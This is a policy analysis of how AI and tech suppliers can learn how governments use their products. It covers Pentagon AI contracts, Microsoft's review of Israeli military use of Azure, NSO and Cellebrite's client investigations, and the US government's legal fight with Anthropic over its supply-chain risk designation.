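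Google seems to have accepted less control. In late April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "all lawful use", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). *The Information*, which first reported the deal, said Google would also adjust its safety settings at the government's request. The contract reportedly gives Google no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", according to a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, but Reuters could not confirm this.

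Google told Axios that it remained committed to the consensus that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the contract's wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

The literal wording of the sentence about vetoes doesn't prevent Google from asking questions. A company can have no say in a decision and still be entitled to hear about it afterwards. But if Turner is right that the limits aren't binding, the department could cross them without breaching the contract and would have little reason to answer Google's questions.

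The public knows even less about the agreements that the Department of War (DoW) announced on May 1 with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. DoW's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives their purpose as "lawful operational use" and quotes no contract terms. Some of the companies were still finalizing details that day, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified* (2026).

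Unnamed sources have disclosed a few terms. *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (Finley and O'Brien, 2026) cites a person familiar with one company's agreement, who said it requires human oversight of missions in which an AI system acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and use consistent with constitutional rights. People briefed on the negotiations told *The New York Times* that at least some companies had obtained safeguards like those Anthropic wanted. The *Times* article, which the Miami Herald republished as *Pentagon makes deals with AI companies to expand classified work*, also reports that the military wants all suppliers to accept a single standard and dislikes giving contractual guarantees.

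If these sources are right, DoW will accept some limits alongside an any-lawful-use clause, at least from suppliers it has good relations with. But the safeguards they describe all limit use, and the sources don't mention any duty to report to the developer or any right for the developer to inspect.

Congress may not know the contracts' terms either. In her July 6 letter, Warren complained that DoW had given lawmakers no details of the contracts except that they permit lawful use. She asked for the full text of all eight and asked whether their terms were identical.

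### What the released contracts contain

The best evidence about the earlier agreements comes from a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. The Intercept received over 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, with help from a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The documents cover the agreements that DoW signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, and some later amendments.

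All four agreements provide for the exchange of information. The companies may receive test data for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and the department's plans for adopting AI. In return, they brief officials on how their models perform, forecast risks and take part in simulated exercises. The department was therefore willing to share sensitive information about its work with suppliers when this would help them build better models, which weakens any claim that they can't be trusted with such information at all. But these provisions concern what the companies should develop in future. Google wouldn't learn from a briefing on a planned use what an office did with Gemini six months later. The wording that The Intercept quotes also describes what the companies could be given, not what they can demand.

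An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated February 27, 2026, comes closer to giving the company a right to check how its model is used. It lets OpenAI place engineers with the military, including at the combatant commands that run operations, to help staff install and use the system. These engineers would probably see a good deal of that use, though secrecy law limits what they could tell OpenAI. The government completely redacted another section of the amendment, called "System Oversight". That section might give OpenAI a right to inspect how the department uses the model, or it might only name the office that supervises the system.

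The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section. This proves little, because the government had not yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes another part of the release, a version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003, that calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted that version. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the department proposed the phrase in an early draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the signed agreement doesn't contain it. The Pentagon also denied agreeing to the phrase and said the document was a draft.

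But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the version with the phrase was the signed one, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. By OpenAI's own account, the department wanted the clause, but it is still unclear whether the company ever signed it.

A customer can have innocent reasons for wanting fewer refusals, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did with Claude. But refusals are one of the few safeguards that work when nobody outside the network is watching. A developer that promised to minimize them would need, in exchange, a stronger right to ask how the customer uses the model.

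### The right to stop

OpenAI wrote that it could terminate its agreement if the department broke the terms, "as with any contract", but US government contracts often differ from other contracts in this respect. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that under the ordinary procurement rules, a supplier that accuses the government of a breach must keep working until the dispute is resolved. If it stops, it may be in breach itself, and officials record its performance in a database that they consult before awarding later contracts.

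These rules may not apply to the AI agreements. OpenAI's 2025 award was a prototype "other transaction" agreement, according to DefenseScoop. Such agreements fall outside most procurement rules, so the parties can write their own terms for disputes. If a developer supplies a model through a prime contractor, the contractor may still have to keep working.

A supplier that can't stop work during a contract can usually decline to renew it. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel its work on Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. Google's managers refused, and Trope thinks the company probably had no right to cancel. Google finished the work and didn't seek the follow-on contracts.

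Israel's contract for Project Nimbus, a cloud program for its public bodies that Google and Amazon won in 2021, reportedly restricts suppliers much more. In October 2025 *The Guardian*, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that leaked documents from Israel's finance ministry indicated that the two companies are barred from suspending or restricting the government's access, even if they conclude that it has broken their terms of service. If they did, they would face financial penalties and legal action. The ministry's analysis was that the government could use any service that Israeli law permits, provided it didn't infringe copyright or resell the technology, which amounts to an any-lawful-use clause.

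The newspaper also reported that the companies had to alert Israel with a coded payment if a foreign court made them hand over Israeli data and barred them from disclosing it. Israel had thus negotiated a right to know what its suppliers were doing, but the reporting describes no similar right for the suppliers to know how Israel used their services.

Both companies denied evading their legal obligations. Google has said that ministries using Nimbus agree to its terms of service and acceptable use policy, and that the contract isn't aimed at classified or military work connected with weapons or intelligence. This doesn't necessarily contradict the leak, because a ministry can be bound by a policy even if the supplier has promised not to enforce it by cutting off service. Microsoft, which sold to Israel's Ministry of Defense on standard commercial terms, was able to switch off services in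 2025.

### The smallest set of terms

A developer could get a right to ask how a government uses its model without limiting that use. This would take five terms, which could be in the same contract as a clause permitting any lawful use.

The first would be a short list of subjects: "The company may ask whether the customer has used the model to choose targets that a weapon then attacks without a person's approval, or to compile profiles of the customer's own residents in bulk." The list should refer to what the model did, whatever the user intended. A government would object that the list reintroduces the supplier's usage policy under another name. It would also point out that bulk searches of residents can be harmless, such as a search for people missing after a flood. A list of questions suits such cases better than a ban, because the government could answer yes and explain.

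The contract must also allow an official to answer the developer's questions and an employee to hear the answers. It could say: "The customer will name an official who can answer, and one cleared employee of the company will need the answers to do work under this contract." This would give the employee the need to know that secrecy rules require. Security officials would dislike having another person to vet and watch, particularly at a company with foreign staff and investors. They might also say that no single official knows what every secret program does.

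The contract could state, "The official will answer yes, no or 'I cannot say' once a year, and within 60 days if the company presents specific evidence." Governments would probably resist the 60-day deadline most, since evidence tends to appear in the press just after an operation, when any answer is most revealing. They could ask for the power to delay. Their lawyers would also worry that a written answer might later appear in court.

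The terms must reach the actual user: "Every contractor between the company and the customer will pass these questions on and include these terms in its own contracts." Without this clause, a developer in Anthropic's position would have rights only against a partner that might not know the answers. The Department of War would complain about delay, because Hegseth's memorandum calls for the latest models to reach the military within 30 days of public release, and an extra round of negotiation with each contractor would make that harder.

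The last term would cover what happens after the company asks a question: "The company will keep the current model running while it waits. If it gets no answer, it may decline to supply the next one. The customer will not penalize it for asking." A government that depends on the model would see the freedom to withhold the next version as a slow veto. If the reports about Nimbus are accurate, Israel would probably refuse the term outright. Washington in particular would find it difficult to promise not to penalize the company, because DoW treated an alleged question as one reason to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. No government is likely to give up its power to exclude a supplier it considers dangerous. It could more easily promise that a question asked under the contract won't count as evidence of danger.

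## How Microsoft and other vendors have investigated state customers

No published AI contract contains terms like these, so a supplier that wants to know how a government used its product usually has to rely on information it already has. No AI developer is publicly known to have investigated a government that bought its model openly. The closest cases involve companies that sell governments cloud services, spyware and tools for unlocking phones. Microsoft's investigation of Israel's Ministry of Defense is the best documented, and it covered AI services as well as storage.

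### No evidence in May

In early 2025 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported, based on leaked records, that dozens of Israeli army units had bought services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, during the war in Gaza. He also reported that Microsoft had given the army extensive access to OpenAI's GPT-4. The Associated Press published its own investigation in February. Microsoft then reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to do more fact-finding.

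The company announced the result on May 15. Fortune described the announcement as apparently its first public acknowledgement of its deep involvement in the war. After interviewing dozens of employees and reading documents, Microsoft (2025) found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, and no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service. The review didn't cover the ministry's own servers or its work on other companies' clouds, which Microsoft couldn't see.

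Microsoft knew more about the emergency help it gave the Israeli government, outside the ordinary contracts, to rescue hostages in the weeks after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. It approved some requests and refused others, so it must have known roughly what each was for. A customer with an ordinary Azure subscription doesn't have to explain what it is using the service for, so the reviewers had to work that out afterwards.

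### What the business records could reveal

On August 6, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* alleged that Unit 8200, Israel's rough equivalent of the National Security Agency, had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls onto Azure. The joint investigation with *The Guardian* and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call drew on interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and on internal Microsoft documents that *The Guardian* had obtained. Three intelligence sources said that officers had used the archive to plan lethal air strikes in Gaza. Several others said it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and that it had never been aware of the surveillance.

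Nine days later the company announced a second review, which the law firm Covington & Burling carried out with help from a technical consultancy. Neither Microsoft nor the two firms opened the ministry's files. On September 25 Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including specific storage and AI services.

A supplier could use its own accounts to check a story about phone calls, but the amount of storage wouldn't be enough evidence by itself. According to the leaked documents, the Israeli military was storing about 11,500 terabytes in the Netherlands by July 2025, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio. The same space would hold four or five million hours of high-definition video, so the data could have been drone footage rather than intercepted calls. The reporters couldn't tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

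Other records can narrow the possibilities. If a customer with a huge archive also pays for software that transcribes and translates speech, the archive probably contains recordings. Emails may be even more useful, because engineers and account managers use them to discuss what a customer needs. According to +972 Magazine, one internal document described Microsoft's contact with the unit as daily.

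Microsoft confirmed that its records of Dutch storage and AI services supported elements of the reporting, but it hasn't published the figures, explained which elements they supported, or stated outright that the ministry broke its terms. It told the ministry of its decision and gave it a chance to show that it had used the disabled services within those terms. This was a reasonable way to act on incomplete evidence, since only the ministry could open the files. But it put the burden of proof on the customer, and an intelligence agency might be unable to prove its innocence without revealing secrets. Microsoft didn't mention in its summary whether the ministry offered any further information.

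### Why the first review missed it

One possible reason is that the first review had a narrower scope. It focused on whether Microsoft's technology had harmed people in Gaza, so an archive of calls from the West Bank could have fallen outside it. But the review also cleared the ministry of breaking the terms of service, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, so the narrower scope can only be part of the explanation.

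The reviewers may also have relied too much on local staff. Arab News, citing *The Guardian*, reports that the "no evidence" finding relied on assurances from Microsoft's employees in Israel. Executives in the United States reportedly came to doubt those assurances later, and wondered whether some of the employees had felt more loyal to their country than to the company. Several of the employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had written online that they had served in it or were reservists. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that nobody was supposed to tell the subsidiary's executives exactly what the files were, but "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out."

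These accounts come from unnamed sources, and disloyalty isn't the only possible explanation. An employee with an Israeli security clearance could have broken the law by answering. Another might have guessed how the customer was using the technology but never asked, and truthfully told the reviewers that he didn't know. Microsoft also estimated in 2023 that the partnership with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Reviewers who interview the managers of such a partnership are asking them to put that revenue at risk.

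By August the investigators also knew what to look for, because the press had named a unit, a type of data and a country. Microsoft described the new allegations as "additional and precise." The Dutch storage was presumably in Microsoft's accounts in May too, but dozens of army units were buying services, and that storage may not have looked suspicious.

Yet *The Guardian* had relied partly on Microsoft's own documents, so the company already had some of the evidence when its first review cleared the ministry. The reviewers could have begun by listing the ministry's largest and fastest-growing accounts and asking the staff responsible to explain each one, since it is harder to give a vague assurance about 11,500 terabytes than about a customer in general.

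### The data moves and the managers leave

The suspension may have done little to stop the surveillance. Israeli military officials told local media that Unit 8200 had expected to lose access and had backed up its data, and that its operational capabilities were undamaged (Berger, 2025, *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*). Sources told *The Guardian* that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon Web Services (The Decoder, 2026, *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use*).

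The suspension could also make the next investigation harder. According to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, Israel's defense units were estimated to have moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google by May 2026. Those companies supply Israel under Project Nimbus, which reportedly bars them from cutting off the government. Israeli Justice Ministry lawyers had already warned in 2022 that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. Berger expects other countries to become more cautious too if such suspensions become common, and thinks security agencies may end up avoiding private suppliers, especially foreign ones.

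In mid-2026 Microsoft published its summary of the investigation, which describes five changes, some based on Covington's suggestions. The company is strengthening its human rights checks before it signs national security contracts and reviewing how it manages security clearances in certain countries outside the United States. It will periodically review how its policies apply when a project grows or a conflict breaks out, and it is giving staff more guidance on acceptable use. Employees can report concerns, anonymously if they wish, through a new channel called Trusted Technology Review.

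Three of the five changes concern Microsoft's own staff, which makes sense if the main failure was that people in Israel knew things headquarters didn't. But an anonymous channel gives engineers little protection if secrecy law forbids them to report, and the summary includes no new duty for customers to explain their use. The first change may matter most, because before signing a contract Microsoft can still ask a ministry why it needs so much storage and refuse the business if it gets no answer.

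In May 2026 Microsoft announced that Alon Haimovich, its general manager in Israel, would leave at the end of the month. Globes reports that he left after a team from headquarters came to examine the subsidiary's work with the ministry, including a claim that local managers hadn't been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several managers in the subsidiary's governance department also left. Globes says Microsoft France took over the subsidiary temporarily, but according to ynetnews' *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?*, company sources denied this.

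Microsoft hasn't confirmed that Haimovich's departure is connected to the probe. Halverson's *Leader of Microsoft Israel to step down amid probe* reports that the company gave no reason beyond his plans for a new career in technology and AI. The company praised him in its announcement for making the subsidiary one of the fastest-growing in its group. According to Globes, Microsoft had appointed him partly to win more government business, which would have made him a poor choice to check on the government's conduct.

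### The critics' case against Microsoft

The day after the suspension, Human Rights Watch and five other organizations wrote to Microsoft. Human Rights Watch called the suspension an important first step. The groups wanted Microsoft to re-examine every contract with Israeli authorities, suspend any service that contributed to abuses, and end the relationship in those cases. They also asked about the scope of the review, which Microsoft had publicly described only in terms of the allegations about one unit.

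No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign that Microsoft employees founded in 2024, wants the company to cut all ties with the Israeli military and government. After Haimovich's departure was announced, the group accused Microsoft of scapegoating a few individuals (The National, 2026). Microsoft has fired several employees over protests against its Israeli contracts.

Microsoft has defended a narrower action. Smith told employees that the company decides which services to offer, that it doesn't provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians anywhere, and that its work protecting Israel's cybersecurity would continue. The company told Human Rights Watch that it planned to reply to the letter at the end of October 2025, once its investigation was further along. In 2026 it published a summary, which it called a final update. The summary doesn't describe a review of all the Israeli contracts,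 although Globes reports that headquarters went on to examine other units.

Advocacy groups have a good argument for a wider review, because Microsoft suspended the services that journalists had told it about, and there is no reason to think the journalists had found everything. Anadolu Agency's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* reports a new allegation that two groups, the Rights Forum and Eko, made in December 2026. Citing internal records from a Microsoft whistleblower, they say the company's Dutch servers support an app Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits for work or medical care. They have asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate. Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026) describes how other organizations urged Microsoft to release its full factual findings.

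Storage records for one unit can support suspending that storage, but ending every service is harder to justify on the evidence Microsoft has published. The records don't show whether a ministry's email or cybersecurity services contribute to abuses, so Microsoft would have to examine those services separately.

### NSO Group's procedure for investigating clients

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells governments Pegasus, spyware that can secretly take over a phone. It has published a more detailed procedure for investigating its clients than any AI developer. NSO described this procedure in an October 2020 letter to Amnesty International (NSO Group, 2021). When someone reports misuse, the head of compliance makes a preliminary inquiry, usually with outside lawyers. If the circumstances warrant it, NSO suspends the client's access at this stage, before it knows whether the report is true.

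If the allegation seems credible, NSO starts a full investigation. It questions the client, commissions reports from outside firms, examines technical evidence as far as it can, and studies the country's law. A board committee oversees the investigation, which normally takes no more than 60 days. NSO may then end the contract or add restrictions.

NSO also designed its product and contracts to support investigations. NSO Group's *Human Rights Policy* (2019) states that its products can log how clients use them and that clients must report any misuse they learn of. NSO still has to obtain data from the client, but under the policy it may cut off a client that refuses to cooperate with an investigation. Microsoft, by contrast, invited the ministry to explain itself only after switching off the services.

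NSO Group's *NSO Transparency Report* states that by 2021 the company had disconnected five customers after investigating misuse since 2016, and had stopped working with five over human rights concerns. The company put the lost revenue at more than $100 million. According to *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims*, NSO reported suspending or terminating six government customers in 2022 and 2023. In 2024 it opened three investigations. It dropped one customer, required another to accept human rights training and monitoring, and gave no information about the third.

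NSO didn't name any of these customers, so outsiders can't check whether it dropped the worst offenders or the least profitable ones. The committee that oversaw investigations in 2021 wasn't very independent. Its members were NSO's chief executive, general counsel and executive chairman, and two people from Novalpina, the investment firm that then controlled NSO. One of those two, a senior adviser at the firm, chaired the committee and counted as its independent member.

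People who bring evidence to NSO may learn very little. Amnesty International wrote to the company in late 2019 and mid-2020 with information that someone had used its spyware against three activists in Morocco. Amnesty International (2021) then asked whether this had led to a thorough investigation. NSO replied that it had finished its inquiries but couldn't reveal the result or confirm that Morocco was a customer. It added that, according to press reports, the activists might have done things a state could legitimately investigate.

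Human Rights Watch had a similar experience when it complained in January 2022 that someone had used Pegasus against Lama Fakih, its Middle East and North Africa director. According to Human Rights Watch (2022), NSO promised an initial assessment that month and responded on June 27, but failed to explain the targeting. The response took well over twice the 60 days that NSO had called normal for a full investigation.

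A more basic weakness is that NSO's policy relies on victims to report spyware designed to escape their notice. Axios' *Controversial spyware firm claims new human rights safeguards* (2019) reports that John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, questioned this reliance when NSO announced the policy. A victim who does notice must let NSO disclose some identifying information about the phone or its owner. If that information goes to the government client, the victim has in effect told the government that he knows it is watching him.

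### Cellebrite in Serbia

Cellebrite, another Israeli company, makes equipment that police use to unlock phones and copy their contents. In December 2024 Amnesty International reported that Serbian police and intelligence officers had used it on the phones of journalists and activists. Amnesty also found Serbian spyware called NoviSpy on some of the phones. One of these phones belonged to Slaviša Milanov, a journalist who had left it at a police station's reception after a traffic stop.

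Cellebrite answered that its tools don't install spyware and promised to investigate. In February 2025 it announced that it had stopped "the relevant customers" in Serbia from using its products, but it didn't name them or explain what it had examined. Police operate the equipment themselves on phones in their custody, so Cellebrite wouldn't ordinarily know whose phones they open or whether they have a warrant. Amnesty had that evidence because it had examined the phones.

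The investigation took about ten weeks. Amnesty later reported that Serbian police had used a Cellebrite product on a student protester's phone on December 25, nine days after Amnesty's first report. An immediate suspension of the kind NSO describes might have prevented this, but it would also have stopped the police from opening phones in ordinary criminal cases. That drawback is easier to accept if the supplier can suspend one unit, as Microsoft did, rather than a whole police force.

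### From cloud storage and spyware to AI models

Outsiders supplied the first evidence in every case here where the source of that evidence is public. Journalists prompted both of Microsoft's reviews, and human rights groups took their findings to NSO and Cellebrite. These cases probably overstate how often outsiders prompt investigations, because a company can privately resolve a case it discovers itself. NSO's totals show that some investigations stay private, but NSO hasn't published what prompted them.

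An AI developer may get less help from outsiders. Cellebrite's tools and Pegasus can leave traces on a victim's phone, which a laboratory such as Amnesty's can find. An agency that gives a model a file of purchased location data leaves no trace on the phones of the people in the file. They will probably never know that a model assembled their profiles, so they can't complain to its developer. The Microsoft case is closer to this situation, and the evidence in it came from leaked documents and from people inside Microsoft and the intelligence service.

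A model's billing records can reveal bulk surveillance but not searches for one person. Multiple sources told +972 Magazine that Unit 8200 aimed to store a million calls an hour. If each call contained 500 words, a model that summarized them all would read half a billion words an hour, and the developer or cloud provider could hardly overlook the bill. But an officer who later asked the model about one person in the archive would add almost nothing to the bill. A developer could use billing records to find bulk processing, then ask the customer what it was for.

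A developer could also follow NSO in requiring a usage log and obliging customers to cooperate with investigations. The log could stay on the agency's network, where staff with security clearances would examine it if the developer received specific evidence of misuse. Claude Gov's monitoring tool already kept a similar log, but with no known duty to share it. NSO's history suggests that someone other than the supplier's executives should oversee the investigation, and that the supplier should publish how many cases it opens and how they end.

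Developers that place engineers with a military should expect the difficulty Microsoft had with its Israeli staff. The engineers OpenAI may place under its contract could depend on the department for their clearances and on the contract for their jobs. OpenAI would do well to compare the engineers' reports with usage figures from its own systems, where it has them.

Microsoft could disable storage because it ran the servers. A developer that has handed over its model for use on a classified network can't do the same, and may only be able to withhold the next version. Even a developer that hosts its own model might achieve no more than Microsoft did. An agency can send its prompts to another company's model more easily than Unit 8200 could move thousands of terabytes, and the US Department of War already has several suppliers.

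## Retaliation against developers that ask or refuse

A government with several suppliers can drop one that annoys it. In 2026 the US government went further and tried to cut Anthropic off from other customers as well. By then Anthropic had refused a contract term and publicly criticized the Department of War's position, and one of its executives had allegedly questioned how the military used Claude. A developer that only wants to ask questions needs to know which of these acts the government was punishing.

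Under US law, an agency may choose another supplier when a company refuses its terms, but it normally can't punish a company for criticizing the government, because the First Amendment protects such speech. The law is less clear on a developer's private question to a contractor. The question is speech, but the developer asks it in the course of business, and an official may suspect that a refusal will follow.

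### The Operation Incident

US forces captured Nicolás Maduro on January 3, 2026. Axios later reported an allegation that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor whether the military had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic denied this and said its talks with partners had covered only routine technical matters.

Under Secretary Emil Michael accused Anthropic's "leadership" of questioning a permitted use in his memorandum of March 2. In a declaration two weeks later, he explained that he meant a comment by one unnamed executive to a company that supplies the department with operational support software.

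Anthropic suggested to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, that the episode was a misunderstanding, according to the court's opinion as quoted and summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). But Anthropic had itself submitted press reports that described it as raising concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the raid. These accounts are hard to reconcile. Raising concerns goes further than asking whether the military used Claude, and neither sounds like a routine technical discussion. A remark about how well Claude had performed could have come to sound like a moral objection as people repeated it, but there is no public record of the conversation.

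Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government's record of the Operation Incident did not show what the executive had questioned or that Anthropic had tried to stop anything.

### Michael's memorandum

Michael described Anthropic as a risk that grew in steps. It began as a "potentially manageable" negotiation over technical and business matters. The risk increased when Anthropic insisted on limits stricter than the law, and again when it asked for an "approval role" in operational decisions. Then, he wrote, the company exploited the talks for publicity and became hostile in the press. The question to the contractor came last. It was one of the official reasons for punishing Anthropic, but Michael presented it as having "further compounded" the existing hostility.

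The memorandum contained no evidence for the approval role. Michael first attributed it to the December 2025 meeting about real-time exceptions to the red lines on March 24, three weeks after the designation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to restrict operational decisions except through its usage policy.

A call for permission comes before the act and concerns a prohibited use, whereas the question to the contractor, by Michael's own account, concerned a permitted use. He could list both as threats because each brought the company closer to military operations.

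The four-page memorandum was the government's entire analysis of the risk. Michael dated it one business day after Secretary of War Pete Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. The department's regulations assign this assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while serving as the department's negotiator with Anthropic.

### From the ultimatum to the designations

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" but demanded that Anthropic accept an any-lawful-use clause by 5 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act and use Claude without the restrictions. The act lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because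 the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. President Donald Trump announced his response the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, and Hegseth followed about an hour later. Both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and Hegseth complained of its "arrogance", but neither mentioned a question about a raid.

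| Measure | What it did | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to use the Defense Production Act, February 24 | Would have forced Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions | Lin cited it as evidence against the government |
| Trump's federal ban, February 27 | Told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for some to phase it out | Lin held that it was unlawful retaliation |
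| Hegseth's bar on contractors, February 27 | Told every company doing business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic | The government conceded that no statute authorized it; Lin held it unlawful |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252, March 3 | Excluded Anthropic from procurement for national security systems | Lin set it aside on August 27 |
| Designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713, March 3 | Excluded Claude from the department's supply chain, including its contractors' work on department systems | The D.C. Circuit upheld it on September 25; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

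Agencies with no part in the dispute complied quickly. The Treasury and the federal housing finance regulator ended all use of Anthropic's products. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude, and the State Department told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

### Two laws with different definitions

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole power to review designations under section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Lin heard the challenge to everything else.

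Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, such as a hostile state hiding malicious code in a component. A company that openly states which contract terms it will accept isn't committing such an act. She also found that the department had ignored the law's safeguards. The law required Hegseth to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available and to explain to Congress which ones he had considered. He told Congress that none was available, but didn't discuss any.

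According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit read section 4713 much more broadly. The section covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that this requires no bad motive, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions."

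Anthropic argued that it couldn't manipulate a model the department was already running, because it had no access to it. The majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. Lin had also considered future models, but she didn't think they created an emergency because the department tests each one and decides when to install it.

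The majority's reasoning could apply to almost any AI supplier, because every developer trains its models and nearly every model refuses something. In the California case, the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. If so, whether a developer is designated or approved depends heavily on how far the secretary trusts it.

Judge Karen Henderson objected to this in her dissent. Section 4713 lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so she thought the word meant deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, the law wasn't meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated too.

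The judges in Washington also accepted that the department had no time for a narrower remedy. The majority wrote that the department had made "a clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of a "granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by each prime contractor. The department knew so little about how its contractors used the model that finding out looked harder than removing it. Regular reports on use, which a developer might want, could have helped the department too.

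### Punishment for refusing or for criticizing?

The two rulings are compatible on the statutes alone. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The courts disagreed more seriously about the government's motive.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions, and that the government hadn't shown it would have acted the same way without that criticism. The department had worked with Anthropic's restrictions for two years and given the company a Top Secret clearance. The private talks had been cordial, and nobody in the record described Anthropic as untrustworthy until the dispute reached the press. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close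 here."

The D.C. Circuit found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion. In September the majority wrote that the department had excluded Anthropic because the company wouldn't agree to an essential contract term. In April, when the court declined to suspend the supply-chain risk designation, it had already called the company's refusal "the impetus" for Hegseth's decision, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

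Refusal better explains the loss of military business. Hegseth tied the designation to the clause in his ultimatum, two days before Amodei's public statement. The two peaceful years are also weaker evidence than Lin suggested, since officials can be content with a supplier's terms until they need different ones, and the department didn't ask Anthropic to remove all its limits until fall 2025.

But a refused clause in a military contract doesn't explain why a housing regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sold boots to the army couldn't buy a chatbot from Anthropic for its accounting department. Public anger at Anthropic explains these measures much better. The D.C. Circuit didn't have to explain them because it was reviewing only the exclusion from the department's supply chain.

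OpenAI's experience also suggests that refusal was not the only reason for the ban. Within days of the ban, OpenAI announced limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the department accepted them. OpenAI had agreed to the words "all lawful purposes", which may have mattered most to Hegseth, and it had not argued with him in the newspapers throughout February.

### What remains undecided

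Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court hadn't decided by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably grant the rehearing. That prediction rests on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

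The government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). It had already appealed her preliminary injunction of March 26, but both sides agreed to pause that case until the D.C. Circuit ruled. For now, civilian agencies can use Claude, while the Department of War can keep it out of its own systems and those its contractors run for it. Thayer, the America First Policy Institute lawyer who supported the government, thought Lin had given too little weight to the military's needs, but agreed with her that invoking national security shouldn't end judicial review.

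### How much Anthropic stood to lose

In a declaration filed in its lawsuit, Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The 2026 loss would be at least 20 times what its two-year, $200 million agreement with the department could bring in per year. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government hadn't rebutted Anthropic's estimates.

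The measures had already done some damage when Judge Lin blocked them four weeks after Trump's post. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic to ask what the measures meant for them. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had switched to a competitor's model for its civilian work with the Food and Drug Administration.

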